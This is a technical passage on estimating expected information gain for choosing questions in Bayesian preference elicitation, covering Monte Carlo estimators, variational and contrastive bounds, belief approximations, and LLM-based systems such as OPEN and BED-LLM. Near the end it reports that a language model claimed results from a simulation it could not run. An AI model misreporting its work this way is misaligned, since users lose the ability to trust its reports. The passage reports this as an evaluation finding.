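EIG(q) ≈ −Σ p̂(y) log₂ p̂(y) − (1/N) Σ H(y | θ_n, q).

The sum over y covers every possible answer, and the other sums run over the samples. This enumeration estimator needs only the samples and a response model that gives the probability of each answer. The same samples can be used for every answer and every candidate query.

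Suppose the hotel assistant doesn't know the exact shares of the guest types but has a sample of ten guests, with four of type T1, three of T2 and three of T3.

| Query | Average chance of the first option | Entropy of the answer | Average entropy given the type | Estimated EIG | Exact EIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a or b | 0.66 | 0.925 | 0.469 | 0.456 | 0.358 |
| c or d | 0.54 | 0.995 | 0.628 | 0.367 | 0.425 |

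The sample contains three nightlife guests instead of the two implied by the belief, which is enough to put the queries in the wrong order. About a third of samples of ten contain three or more nightlife guests. With 1,000 samples, the estimate for "a or b?" is typically within about 0.015 bits of the true value, and the order is wrong about one time in a thousand.

The enumeration estimator tends to give slightly low values. Entropy is concave, so random errors in p̂ reduce the estimated entropy on average. For "a or b?" the average shortfall is 0.04 bits with ten samples and 0.0004 bits with 1,000. With a single sample, the two terms of the formula are equal, so the estimate is always zero.

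Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2017), in *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators*, proved that the error of this estimator shrinks at the same rate as in ordinary Monte Carlo. They tested it by estimating the EIG of the question "Would you prefer £A now, or £100 in 50 days?" for each value of A from 1 to 100. In their model, a typical person values the delayed £100 at about £64 today. With 10,000 samples, the estimates varied far less between runs than those from nested Monte Carlo, the general method for answers that cannot be listed.

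The same approach works with three possible answers and with samples that have unequal weights. In *Causal Preference Elicitation*, Bonilla, Zhao and Steinberg (2026) ask an expert about pairs of variables, such as two proteins in a cell. The expert can say that the first directly influences the second, that the second directly influences the first, or that neither does. Here θ is a diagram of causes and effects. Each sampled diagram's weight rises when the diagram agrees with the expert's answers, and these weights replace the 1/N in the formula. In a test with 11 proteins, 40 answers simulated from a published reference network removed about 14 errors from the estimated diagram.

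### Nested Monte Carlo

Listing every answer becomes impractical when people rank ten items, because there are 3.6 million possible orders. It is impossible when they reply in free text or on a continuous scale. The program then has to sample answers as well. It draws a θ_n from the belief, draws an answer y_n that a person with those parameters might give, and estimates the probability of that answer from M further samples of θ:

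EIG(q) ≈ (1/N) Σ log₂ [ P(y_n | θ_n, q) / ( (1/M) Σ P(y_n | θ_{n,m}, q) ) ].

The outer sum runs over n from 1 to N and the inner over m from 1 to M. The method is called nested Monte Carlo because each term of the outer average contains a second average. It needs a response model that can sample answers and compute their probabilities.

Nested Monte Carlo overestimates the EIG on average. The logarithm changes more when the inner average is too low than when it is too high by the same amount, so the logarithm of the denominator is too low on average, and subtracting it makes the estimate too large. The hotel query "a or b?" has a true EIG of 0.358 bits, but the average estimate is 0.81 bits with M = 1 and 0.40 bits with M = 10. The estimate with M = 1 even exceeds 0.531 bits, the most that any two-way question could give this assistant.

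Rainforth and colleagues showed that if M stays fixed while N grows, this bias remains and the estimate converges to the wrong value. The mean squared error has one term proportional to 1/N, from random variation, and another proportional to 1/M², from the bias. If the total computation is C = N × M, the best split for large C makes N proportional to M². The mean squared error then falls as C^(−2/3), so the error falls as C^(−1/3), compared with C^(−1/2) for ordinary Monte Carlo. Cutting the error tenfold therefore takes about a thousand times more computation with nested Monte Carlo and a hundred times more with ordinary Monte Carlo.

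These rates apply to large budgets. In one test by Rainforth and colleagues, the best allocation of 1,000 total samples had N and M both near 32. The best share for N rose as the budget grew.

### Removing the bias

Multilevel Monte Carlo recovers the ordinary rate. It starts with a rough estimate Δ₀, which uses one outer sample and a small number M₀ of inner samples, and adds a series of corrections:

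EIG(q) = average of (Δ₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + …).

The correction Δ_ℓ is an estimate from M₀ × 2^ℓ inner samples minus the mean of two estimates, each from a different half of those samples. A half-sample estimate has the same expected value as the full estimate from the level below. When the corrections are summed over all levels, the intermediate terms therefore cancel on average, leaving the value that infinitely many inner samples would give.

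A program can estimate the infinite sum of corrections by picking one level ℓ at random, computing only that Δ_ℓ, and dividing it by the probability of picking that level. The estimate is correct on average. If the probability is proportional to 2^(−τℓ), τ must be above 1 to keep the average number of inner samples finite and below 2 to keep the variance finite. With τ = 1.5 and M₀ = 1, the program uses about two inner samples per draw on average, and roughly one draw in 33,000 uses 1,024 or more.

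*Unbiased MLMC stochastic gradient-based optimization of Bayesian experimental designs* (Goda, Hironaka and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea to estimate the gradient of the EIG, which shows how to change a query to make it more informative. The method worked on a simple test problem and on a more realistic one about how a drug moves through the body. It needs the same inputs as nested Monte Carlo. Its estimates are unbiased, so it suits cases where even a small bias would matter, such as a long search whose result the bias could change. However, each estimate takes more computation and can vary more. As of Rainforth and colleagues' 2023 review, nobody had compared the method experimentally with the variational methods described below.

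Quasi-Monte Carlo methods can reduce the computation further by spreading sample points evenly, whereas independent random points leave gaps and clumps. *Median randomized quasi-Monte Carlo for nested integration* (2026) reports that an earlier multilevel method using such points came close to needing work proportional to the error to the power −8/9. At that rate, cutting the error tenfold takes about eight times as much work. The 2026 method takes the median of several randomized runs instead of the mean, which limits the effect of a few bad runs.

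### Learning the missing distribution

Nested Monte Carlo estimates the probability of each sampled answer separately, even when two answers are nearly the same. *Variational Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (2019) instead proposes training one function on simulated pairs of θ and y and using it for all the answers. The total computation C is then the sum of the computation for training and for the final average, rather than their product. If the function can match the true distribution, the error falls as C^(−1/2).

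One version trains a function g(y) to approximate P(y | q), the overall distribution of answers. Putting it into the formula gives an upper bound:

EIG(q) ≤ average of log₂ [ P(y | θ, q) / g(y) ].

The bound exceeds the true EIG by the KL divergence from the true distribution to g, which is never negative, so training can minimize the bound without going below the true EIG. If g gave the quiet hotel a 60% chance in "a or b?" when the true figure is 74%, the estimate would be 0.42 bits instead of 0.358. This version suits simple answers, such as a rating on a scale, when θ has many dimensions, but it still needs the response model's probabilities.

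Another version trains a function r(θ | y) to guess the posterior from the answer, and gives a lower bound:

EIG(q) ≥ average of log₂ [ r(θ | y) / P(θ) ].

Here training raises the bound. A function that ignored the answer and always returned the prior would give a bound of zero. This version suits long or complicated answers when θ has few dimensions, and it only requires simulating answers, not computing their probabilities.

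If the trained function is too simple to match the truth, more samples cannot remove the remaining error. A third version avoids this by using r to choose the inner samples of nested Monte Carlo, so that most of them are values of θ that could plausibly have produced the answer. It then reweights each sample's contribution to correct for this choice. The estimate still tends to be too high, but the error disappears as M grows, even if r is inaccurate. This version takes more computing but is the safest of the three when time allows.

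*Variational Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* compared the methods, with equal computing budgets, on an economic example in which the system offers a simulated consumer a price for a good and observes the response. The errors below combine bias and random scatter and are in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits).

| Method | Direction of the bias | Typical error (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned distribution of answers | High | 0.06 |
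| Nested Monte Carlo with a learned posterior | High | 0.11 |
| Learned posterior | Low | 0.23 |
| Ordinary nested Monte Carlo | High | 0.40 |
| Gaussian approximation to the posterior | Either | 0.43 |

The Gaussian approximation is closely related to the log-determinant formula from D-optimal design. It was the least accurate of these five methods on the consumer example, but the most accurate on a different benchmark, where the model was linear with Gaussian noise and the approximation was exact.

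Better estimates also led to better questions. In a harder test, a simulated consumer had an unknown utility function and each question had six adjustable quantities. Random questions revealed almost nothing about the function. The system found the consumer's true parameters faster when it chose questions with the learned distribution of answers than when it used nested Monte Carlo, which performed worst at the start, when the belief was still wide. These results are averages over ten runs, and the answers were simulated from the same model that the system used.

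*Active Inference with People* (2026), which describes a system for running adaptive experiments on human participants, favors a variational estimator over nested Monte Carlo because it converges faster. One of its experiments used 400 training steps with 400 samples each, then 10,000 samples for the final estimate.

The lower bound seems to become harder to use after the first question, because its formula contains the density P(θ) of the current belief, which a program can usually compute only up to an unknown constant. The constant is the same for every query, so it doesn't change their ranking, but it shifts the bound by an unknown number of bits. A rule that stops asking questions when the best query offers less than, say, 0.1 bits therefore needs another estimator.

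### The contrastive bound

A small change to nested Monte Carlo turns it from an overestimate into an underestimate. The change is to include θ₀, the sample that produced the answer, in the inner average:

EIG(q) ≥ average of log₂ [ P(y | θ₀, q) / ( (1/(L + 1)) Σ P(y | θ_l, q) ) ].

The sum runs from l = 0 to L, so it includes θ₀, the sample that generated the answer. *A Unified Stochastic Gradient Approach to Designing Bayesian-Optimal Experiments* (Foster, Jankowiak and colleagues, 2019) calls the other L samples contrastive. The score measures how well the answer identifies the person who gave it among L + 1 candidates. Nested Monte Carlo has its largest errors when the answer is improbable under every inner sample, which makes the denominator far too small. Including θ₀ prevents this, but the denominator then tends to be too large.

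For the hotel query "a or b?", the two methods approach the true value of 0.358 bits from opposite sides:

| Inner samples (M or L) | Nested Monte Carlo, average estimate | Contrastive bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.362 | 0.354 |

Computing both an upper and a lower bound shows how accurate each one is. The contrastive bound needs the same inputs as nested Monte Carlo and no training, but with L contrastive samples it cannot exceed log₂(L + 1) bits, because its denominator averages L + 1 likelihoods, one of which is the numerator. The limit is 6.7 bits with 100 samples, which is ample for a comparison. A paragraph of free text that carried 20 bits would need about a million samples.

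Drawing the contrastive samples from the belief works best when one answer changes the belief only a little. For more informative answers, Foster and colleagues draw them from a learned posterior and reweight them. The bound is then exact if the learned posterior is exact, and otherwise approaches the true expected information gain as the number of contrastive samples, L, grows. The contrastive bound is also a common training objective for networks that learn to ask questions.

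A program that has to reuse a small set of samples can produce the same underestimate by accident. If the outer and inner averages share samples, the inner average for each answer includes the θ that generated it, unless the program leaves that θ out.

### Response models that can only be simulated

Sometimes a program can simulate a person's answers but cannot calculate their probabilities. Suppose a guest's choice depends on θ and also on mood, tiredness and personal habits that the system doesn't need to learn. The program can sample these factors and then an answer, but the probability of the answer given θ alone is an average over all their possible values. That puts a second average inside a logarithm, so expected information gain is hard to estimate even for a comparison with two answers.

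The learned posterior still works, because it needs only simulated pairs of θ and y. *Implicit Deep Adaptive Design* (2021) describes how to use it throughout an interview. After the person answers, the system puts the answer into the learned posterior and uses the result as the prior for the next question. This requires no separate update, but any error in the learned posterior carries over into later questions.

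Another method learns two functions, one for the distribution of answers given θ and one for the overall distribution of answers, and averages the logarithm of the ratio of the two. It suits simple answers, but errors in the functions can make the estimate too high or too low, so the estimate is not a bound. *Variational Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* proves a limit on the error and trains both functions by minimizing that limit. When the true probabilities of answers given θ are available, there is no reason to prefer this method to learning only the overall distribution.

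Foster and colleagues prove that the contrastive bound still holds if any non-negative function of θ and y replaces the response model's probabilities. The system can therefore train that function together with the rest of the bound, and a badly trained function can only make the estimate too low.

An older method uses logistic regression to estimate the ratio P(y | θ, q) / P(y | q) directly. On a benchmark with individual differences between participants, its typical error was 0.46 nats, against 0.06 for the two learned functions and 0.07 for the learned posterior. The 2019 study also used the two-function method in a live experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk about how people respond to features of stylized faces. After each response, the system updated its model and chose the next question from 36 possibilities. It became more certain about the effects shared by all participants than it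 did with random questions.

### Finding the best query

The simplest way to find the best query is to score every candidate and choose the highest. Scoring all the pairs in a catalogue of 1,000 options with 1,000 samples of θ requires computing about half a billion response probabilities per round. The number of pairs grows with the square of the catalogue's size, so larger catalogues need a shortlist. Some programs instead give every query a rough score first, then use most of their samples on the promising ones.

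Bonilla and colleagues shortlist pairs using a quickly computed measure of how much the sampled diagrams disagree about each one, and calculate the EIG only for the shortlisted pairs. In their test with 50 genes, which form 2,450 ordered pairs, a fixed list ranked by EIG before the first answer did well at first and then stalled, while the adaptive EIG system kept improving and was clearly ahead by 100 questions. Asking about the pair the diagrams disagreed on most made the results worse as the number of questions grew. The disagreement measure was therefore useful for discarding weak questions but poor for choosing which one to ask.

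If the options can vary continuously, like the settings of a machine, the program can improve a query by gradient ascent, changing the options step by step in whichever direction raises the score. For comparisons under a logit or probit model, the enumeration estimate is a smooth function of the options, so the program can apply gradient ascent to it directly. For other kinds of answers, Foster and colleagues apply gradient ascent to a lower bound and train its learned function at the same time, which improves both the query and the estimate.

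It matters that the bound is a lower one, because maximizing an upper bound could favor questions for which the approximation is poor, whether or not they are informative. In Foster and colleagues' experiments, the joint method consistently found better designs than methods that estimate the EIG at one point at a time and pass it to a separate optimizer. The gains were largest when the design had many adjustable quantities. Gradient ascent doesn't apply directly to a fixed catalogue of hotels, because there is no small step from one hotel to the next.

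A system can also construct a good query with little searching. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* represents a person as a point in the same space as the items and assumes they prefer whichever item is closer. The system places the two options on opposite sides of its best estimate of that point, so that both answers are equally likely. It separates them along the direction in which its belief about the point is most spread out, so that the person probably has a clear preference. The response model makes answers less reliable when the options are too close together or too far apart, so the system uses a one-dimensional search to find the best distance between them.

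For example, suppose the system estimates that a guest's ideal hotel costs about £100 a night and is 2 km from the centre, with much more uncertainty about the price than the distance. It would offer two hotels 2 km from the centre, perhaps one at £70 and one at £130.

With 500 items in ten dimensions there are 124,750 pairs, and scoring them all takes about 12,000 times as many operations as constructing one query, ignoring constants. However, the construction first chooses the midpoint that maximizes the first half of the EIG formula, then chooses the direction and distance that minimize the second half. A different midpoint might give a higher EIG overall. The derivation also assumes a Gaussian belief.

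The constructed items may not exist, and replacing each with the nearest real item can give a pair with a quite different midpoint and direction. The paper's method instead filters the real pairs by how well they match the constructed one as a pair, then calculates the EIG for the best matches. On artificial data in ten dimensions, this was as accurate as scoring every pair and took less time. Choosing among the nearest neighbours of each constructed item did as well with 500 items, but stopped improving when there were only 100. On summaries of Reddit posts, each represented by 128 numbers, the filtered method was nearly as accurate as full scoring and took much less time. That test used the recorded choices of only one randomly selected person.

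When any setting is possible, the system can ask the constructed query directly. In tests on artificial data in four dimensions, constructed queries beat the best pairs from a pool of 500 items. They also beat an earlier construction method when answers were noisier, though that method assumed a different response model. In the last experiment, the system tuned the controller of a simulated wheeled robot to follow a path closely. Constructed queries gave the lowest tracking error in every test, though scoring a pool of candidates sometimes did about as well.

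## Approximating the belief over reward functions

Every estimator in the previous section starts from samples of θ, which are drawn from the system's current belief. Updating that belief with Bayes' rule requires dividing by P(y | q), an average over every possible θ. For three guest types, this average is a sum of three products. For a reward function with ten continuous weights, it is a ten-dimensional integral, which generally has no closed form once the person has given a few logit or probit answers. Systems therefore store and update an approximate belief. The approximation affects which question the system asks next, because a query scores well only if the stored belief still contains the uncertainty that the query would resolve.

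### Particles

A particle filter represents the belief as a weighted list of complete guesses at θ, called particles, which it draws from the prior. After each answer, it multiplies each particle's weight by P(y | θ, q) and rescales the weights to sum to 1. This is Bayes' rule applied to a finite list, and it works with any response model that gives answer probabilities.

The main weakness of a particle filter is depletion. Suppose a filter has 1,000 particles, and each question concerns something new and splits the belief in half. If the person never makes a mistake, each answer rules out half the particles, and after ten answers about one remains. If the person errs 10% of the time, no weight reaches zero, but the weights become very unequal. After ten answers, the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, falls from 1,000 to about 7.

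A depleted filter chooses queries badly because the few particles that still carry weight tend to predict the same answers. Every query then has an estimated EIG near zero, even if the exact belief is still wide. Adding particles delays depletion, but the delay grows slowly with their number, because 1,000 equally weighted particles can represent at most about 10 bits of uncertainty and a million can represent about 20.

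The standard fix is resampling, which draws a new set of particles from the old one in proportion to their weights. This removes the useless particles but only copies the others, so the number of distinct particles never rises. To get new ones, a system has to shift the copies slightly at random or draw from a smooth distribution fitted to them.

### An adaptive survey

Fukuda and Inoue (2026), in *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences*, use a filter with 2,000 particles to estimate a population's preferences. The vector θ lists the share of people who would choose each of n products. Each question shows some of the products and asks for a favourite, and the probability of picking a product is its share divided by the total share of the products shown. After every answer, the filter resamples by copying existing particles.

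Long lists may discourage people from answering, so Fukuda and Inoue multiply each question's EIG by the estimated chance that someone will respond to a list of that length. To avoid scoring every question, they sort the questions by length, divide them into blocks, and score one random question from each block. They then draw most of the remaining trials from the block with the best result and a fraction ε from the other blocks. This ε-greedy rule comes from research on multi-armed bandit problems. If the scores follow a Gumbel distribution, a formula gives the exact probability that the search finds the best question.

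In a simulation with seven products and 100 questions, the final squared errors were close together:

| How the system chose questions | Final squared error |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.0130 |
| Highest EIG | 0.0152 |
| Highest EIG × chance of a response, scoring all 120 questions | 0.0119 |
| The same score with the ε-greedy search, 80 trials | 0.0117 |

Plain EIG did worse than random choice, presumably because it favoured long lists that often went unanswered. The ε-greedy search cut the computing time for the whole survey only slightly, from 2.76 to 2.28 seconds. With 20 products, however, there would be over a million possible questions, and scoring them all would be impractical.

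Fukuda and Inoue also prove a bound on the error. If every product has a share of at least c, then after T answers

average squared error ≥ (n − 1)² / (4(n − 1)T/c² + J),

where J is the Fisher information in the prior. The bound is a floor, which no method of estimation can beat on average. It therefore does not limit how far a depleted filter can go wrong. It is also loose. With seven products c cannot exceed 1/7, so after 100 answers the floor is at most 0.0003, about a fortieth of the errors in the simulation.

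### Markov chains for weighted sums

Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids the difficult integral. The program starts at some θ and repeatedly proposes a small random change. For both the old and the new θ, it multiplies the prior probability by the probability that a person with that θ would have given all the answers so far. If the new product is higher, the chain moves to the new θ. Otherwise, it moves with probability equal to the new product divided by the old one. The program doesn't need to compute P(y | q), because it would divide both products and so cancels in the ratio.

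After the hotel guest answers "b", the products are 0.04 for T1, 0.04 for T2 and 0.18 for T3. A proposed move from T1 to T3 always succeeds, while a proposed move from T3 to T1 succeeds 22% of the time. In the long run the chain spends 69% of its steps at T3, which is T3's exact posterior probability.

MCMC suits rewards that are weighted sums of features. With logit or probit answers and a Gaussian prior, the posterior over the weights has a single peak, so the chain cannot get stuck on the wrong peak. But successive samples are correlated, and if the chain stops too early, its samples are too similar, as in a depleted filter, and the EIG estimates come out too low. The chain also has to run again after every answer.

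### Fitting a Gaussian

A Gaussian process assigns a value to every option, and systems usually approximate the belief about those values with a Gaussian. The Laplace approximation finds the most probable values, centres the Gaussian there and sets its width from the curvature at the peak. Expectation propagation replaces the effect of each answer with a Gaussian factor, then adjusts the factors in turn until the mean and variance match those implied by the real answer probabilities.

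Suppose the utility difference between options u and v has a mean of 0 and a variance of 16, on a scale where the person's random error has a variance of 1. The person picks u.

| Belief after the answer | Mean difference | Variance | Chance of picking u again | EIG of repeating the question (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 3.10 | 6.41 | 89% | 0.25 |
| Expectation propagation | 3.10 | 6.41 | 87% | 0.35 |
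| Laplace | 1.67 | 4.04 | 77% | 0.42 |

The exact belief is skewed because the answer makes negative reward differences unlikely but barely constrains how large a positive one might be. Its peak is well below its mean, and the Laplace approximation is centered on the peak, so it underestimates how certain this preference is.

Suppose the system could instead ask about an unrelated pair whose difference has a variance of 2, which would gain 0.41 bits. With Laplace, it would repeat the old question and gain 0.25 bits, about 40% less. Expectation propagation also overestimates the gain from repeating the question, but not by enough to make the system choose it.

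Houlsby and colleagues measured the information lost by using approximations to choose items from a cancer dataset. They used long Monte Carlo runs to find the most informative item in a pool, then calculated how much less information each approximation's choice would have given.

| Belief | Information lost, with Monte Carlo averages | Information lost, with the closed-form shortcut |
|---|---|---|
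| Markov chain samples | 0% | 0.2% |
| Expectation propagation | 7.5% | 7.4% |
| Laplace | 41.6% | 40.5% |

The bell-curve approximation that gives BALD its closed form adds almost no error compared with the approximation of the belief. These figures come from one dataset with class labels instead of preferences, and they describe single query choices, not the outcome of a whole interview. They are still a good reason to prefer expectation propagation, which Houlsby and colleagues used in their experiments.

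BALD approximates the belief only once per round. The informative vector machine, an older method for choosing training points for a Gaussian process, makes an approximate update for every candidate point and scores the drop in entropy, so errors in all those updates affect its scores. On an artificial problem with a block of noisy points, it kept choosing points from one class because this made the approximate entropy fall quickly. That fall came from the approximation, and accuracy suffered.

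The kernel's settings are unknown too. Houlsby and colleagues kept them fixed in their experiments, but they derive a score that accounts for this uncertainty by averaging the answer probabilities over the possible settings before computing each entropy. Markov chain Monte Carlo can sample the settings, but it takes much more computing time.

### Neural reward models

Exact inference is intractable for a neural network with millions of weights. A common substitute is an ensemble of several networks trained on the same answers from different random starting points. The system treats the networks as samples from the belief and uses them in the usual EIG estimate. Retraining moves every network toward the new answers, so the ensemble does not deplete as a particle filter does, but the spread among the networks is not guaranteed to match the exact posterior.

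The EIG estimate should use the networks' probabilities, not their votes. Query by committee, an older method, counts votes and picks the item with the most even split. If two networks give the first option probabilities of 51% and 49%, the vote is tied, but the EIG is only 0.0003 bits. At 90% and 10%, the vote is still tied, but the EIG is 0.53 bits. In tests by Houlsby and colleagues, vote counting was often only slightly worse than BALD but did poorly on the problem with noisy points.

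Another substitute keeps most of the network fixed and models uncertainty only in its last layer. The reward is then a weighted sum of features the network has already learned, so the methods for weighted sums apply. The belief contains no uncertainty about the features. If the features do not record whether a hotel allows dogs, every sampled reward function ignores dogs, and a question about dogs has an EIG of zero. Subspace inference is a compromise that samples along a few directions in the network's full weight space.

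### Features from a language model

A system needs a list of features before it can learn their weights. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write the list for OPEN, a system that learned which news articles a person would rather read. GPT-4 named ten features, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranked them by importance. OPEN then used a Bradley–Terry model to maintain an explicit probability distribution over the ten weights. The ranking set only the width of each weight's prior. Every prior was centred on zero, so GPT-4 did not decide whether the person would like a feature.

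Each option in a query had two of the ten features, which allows 990 comparisons. OPEN computed the EIG of each, and GPT-4 turned the comparison with the highest EIG into an ordinary question with two example articles. OPEN represented the belief with particles. To prevent depletion, it fitted a Gaussian to the weighted particles after every answer and drew new particles from it. This keeps the particles distinct, but a Gaussian cannot represent a belief with two separate peaks.

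Handa and colleagues tested OPEN with about 40 paid participants in each of six conditions. Participants answered questions for five minutes, then chose between real articles in 15 pairs. OPEN beat all five alternatives on a measure of how much, and how early, predictions of those choices improved. Given the same answers, the Bayesian model predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did from the transcript. When the Bayesian model made the predictions in both cases, questions chosen by EIG worked better than comparisons GPT-4 wrote unaided. The wording also mattered, since accuracy dropped when people had to read the raw feature lists.

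Participants also ranked the ten features, and these rankings predicted their choices less well than the weights OPEN had learned. People may know which features matter to them but not how much each one matters.

A language model can also supply the prior, though how the system asks for it matters. *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space* (Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff, 2026) describes a system for choosing a home. A language model first interviews the user, and the system turns the interview into five made-up comparisons, which it adds to the belief as if the user had answered them. A Gaussian process with Laplace updates then learns from 25 more comparisons.

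In tests with simulated users and homes in Madrid, the system ranked 48.8% of pairs correctly when the language model stated the feature weights directly, no better than guessing. It ranked 61.3% correctly when the language model only ranked the features and the system drew random weights to fit that ranking, as in OPEN. A fixed set of handwritten weights reached 60.5%, which is indistinguishable from 61.3% given margins of about 2.4 points. The directly stated weights were probably too confident, and 25 comparisons were not enough to correct them.

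### A language model as the belief

OPEN cannot learn a preference its ten features leave out. BED-LLM (Choudhury et al., 2025) has no fixed features, so a hypothesis θ can be any text a language model can write, such as the name of an animal or a paragraph about someone's taste in films. The same model gives the probability of each answer under each hypothesis.

Each round has four steps.

1. The model writes a varied batch of hypotheses that should fit the conversation so far. The system checks each against every past answer and drops it if the model gives any of those answers a probability below 0.2. Hypotheses from the previous round stay if they pass the latest check. All survivors get equal weight.
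2. The model proposes several multiple-choice questions.
3. The system estimates the EIG of each question with the enumeration estimator, averaging over the surviving hypotheses.
4. It asks the best question and records the answer.

The first step is elaborate because the model's own guesses are too narrow. In one game, the model's only information was that the target was a famous person known for the arts and not for science. When Choudhury and colleagues asked it 200 separate times for a random person who fit that description, it gave only six different names, and 87% of its replies were Vincent van Gogh, Salvador Dalí or Frida Kahlo.

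EIG can be computed from the entropy of θ or from the entropy of the answer. The two formulas agree only if the probabilities come from a single joint distribution, and those of a language model do not. Generating θ and then predicting the answer gives a different joint distribution from predicting the answer and then generating θ, so the designer has to pick one. Choudhury and colleagues begin with θ and measure entropy over the answers, because a multiple-choice question has only a few possible answers and the model's probabilities for them are reasonable. When θ is a whole paragraph about someone's film tastes, the model's probability for it is not a useful measure of uncertainty.

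They also keep the second term of the EIG formula, the uncertainty about the answer that remains when θ is known. Most earlier systems of this kind assumed that θ determines the answer, which reduces EIG to maximum entropy sampling and so favours questions whose answers are merely hard to predict. Keeping the second term requires no extra calls to the model.

The overall answer probabilities have to come from averaging over the hypotheses, not from querying the model directly. Suppose half the hypotheses give "yes" a probability of 0.9 and half give it 0.1. The average is 0.5, and the EIG is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If a direct query to the model returned 95% for "yes", the calculation would give 0.29 − 0.47 = −0.18 bits, but expected information gain can't be negative.

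Choudhury and colleagues tested BED-LLM on 20 Questions, with 100 targets in each of three categories and five language models, the newest from 2024. A second language model, which knew the target, gave the answers. BED-LLM had the highest success rate in all 15 combinations. The results for Qwen2.5-72B show what each part contributes:

| Version | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
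| BED-LLM | 95% | 84% | 62% |
| Least predictable answer in place of EIG | 85% | 59% | 51% |
| Entropy measured over hypotheses instead of answers | 68% | 34% | 39% |
| Model picks the best candidate question, without a calculation | 61% | 39% | 40% |
| Hypotheses come straight from the model, without checks | 46% | 26% | 24% |
| Model simply asks its own questions | 45% | 32% | 32% |

The standard errors are between 2 and 5 points. Removing the checks on hypotheses hurt performance the most, leaving the system no better than one that makes no calculation.

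The film test had 200 simulated users, each with a written profile of their tastes. The system asked five questions and recommended ten films, which a language model rated against the profile. BED-LLM's films got higher ratings than those of a model that asked its own questions, but the gap was smaller than in 20 Questions. The gap was clearest when the questioner and the user were played by different model families, which is closer to a real conversation. Because all the users were simulated, the test could not measure how well the model's answer probabilities describe people.

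### Do these beliefs obey Bayes' rule?

EIG is the expected drop in entropy if the system updates by Bayes' rule. BED-LLM's score is an information gain for the joint distribution it builds, but BED-LLM does not update its belief by Bayes' rule. After five answers, it gives equal weight to a hypothesis that assigned each answer a probability of 0.25 and one that assigned each a probability of 0.95, although Bayes' rule would favour the second by almost 800 to 1. It also adds new hypotheses each round. Choudhury and colleagues describe their update as somewhere between Bayes' rule and conditioning the LLM on the conversation.

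Whether the language model could do the whole update itself depends on how coherent its beliefs are. Coherent beliefs don't drift predictably, meaning that the new probabilities, averaged over the possible answers, equal the old ones. Fabian Falck and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models violate this condition on simple simulated data, and *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) extends the result to ordinary question answering. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' updates depart further from Bayes' rule as an interaction goes on, which is a problem for long interviews.

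Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that their results depended heavily on whether the model could reason before answering. They first looked for Dutch books, sets of bets at the model's stated probabilities that lose money whatever happens. When they asked for related probabilities in separate conversations, more than half the sets of probabilities allowed a Dutch book in almost every test. When they asked within one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4. Probabilities from separate prompts are therefore unsafe to combine unless something outside the model makes them consistent, as BED-LLM's averaging does.

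They then compared models with an exact Bayesian program on an invented task of identifying one of eight fictional proteins from measurements. The prompt gave the prior and every probability needed. Without reasoning, the models' final probability for the right protein was at least 30 percentage points lower than the program's. In a small example with four proteins, Gemma 4 gave the two leading candidates 64% and 36%, while the exact probabilities were 97% and 3%. An EIG calculation using the model's probabilities would give 0.94 bits for a perfect test between the two, but the correct value is 0.21 bits.

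With reasoning switched on, Gemma 4 got the example exactly right and matched the program over the whole task. On a harder version with no closed form, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the results of a simulation it could not run, and gave 85% to a protein whose true probability was 26%. When told not to simulate, it gave zero to two proteins whose true probabilities totaled 42%, an error that no later evidence could correct. Once it could run code, it wrote a sound Monte Carlo program and came within about two points of the exact answer.

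Filbry and colleagues conclude that reasoning models may no longer need the strict outer structure of BED-LLM, since models that did the full update themselves performed about as well. But the reasoning is slow and often continued for thousands of words after reaching the right answer. Their tests also leave out the hardest part of learning preferences, which is modeling how people respond. The protein task came with a perfect response model, which nobody has for a real person. In their version of 20 Questions, the Bayesian benchmark used the model's own answer probabilities, so a model could match it while being consistently wrong about how people answer.

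## Networks trained to ask the next question

With the methods described so far, the person has to wait while the system updates its belief and searches for the next query. *Deep Adaptive Design* (Foster, Ivanova and colleagues, 2021) moved this work to a training phase before the first real interview. The method trains a neural network to act as the policy. The network takes the questions and answers so far and returns the next question in milliseconds, without updating a belief or searching. Researchers call this amortization, because the computation used in training is spread over all the interviews that follow.

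### Practising on simulated people

Deep Adaptive Design (DAD) needs a prior and a response model but no data from real people. Each training step works as follows.

1. Draw a person θ₀ from the prior.
2. Let the network ask a question, draw an answer from the response model for θ₀, and repeat until the interview has its full number of questions.
3. Score the interview by how well the answers identify θ₀.
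4. After many such interviews, adjust the network's weights in the direction that raises the average score.

The score is a lower bound on the total EIG, the information gathered over the whole interview. It extends the contrastive bound from a single answer to a complete interview h:

total EIG ≥ average of log₂ [ P(h | θ₀) / ( (1/(L + 1)) Σ P(h | θ_l) ) ].

The sum runs from l = 0 to L. The parameters θ₁ to θ_L represent other people drawn from the prior, and P(h | θ) is the product of the probabilities of the individual answers. Since every θ comes from the prior, training never requires a posterior.

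Suppose the simulated hotel guest is T3, who wants nightlife, and the three contrastive guests are T1, T1 and T2. The interview starts with "a or b?" and the guest says "b". This answer has probability 0.9 for T3 and 0.1 for each of the others, which averages 0.3 over the four guests, so the score is log₂(0.9/0.3) = 1.58 bits. If the guest is asked the same question again and repeats "b", the score rises to 1.95 bits. If the guest says "a" instead, the two answers are equally probable for all four guests and the score drops to zero.

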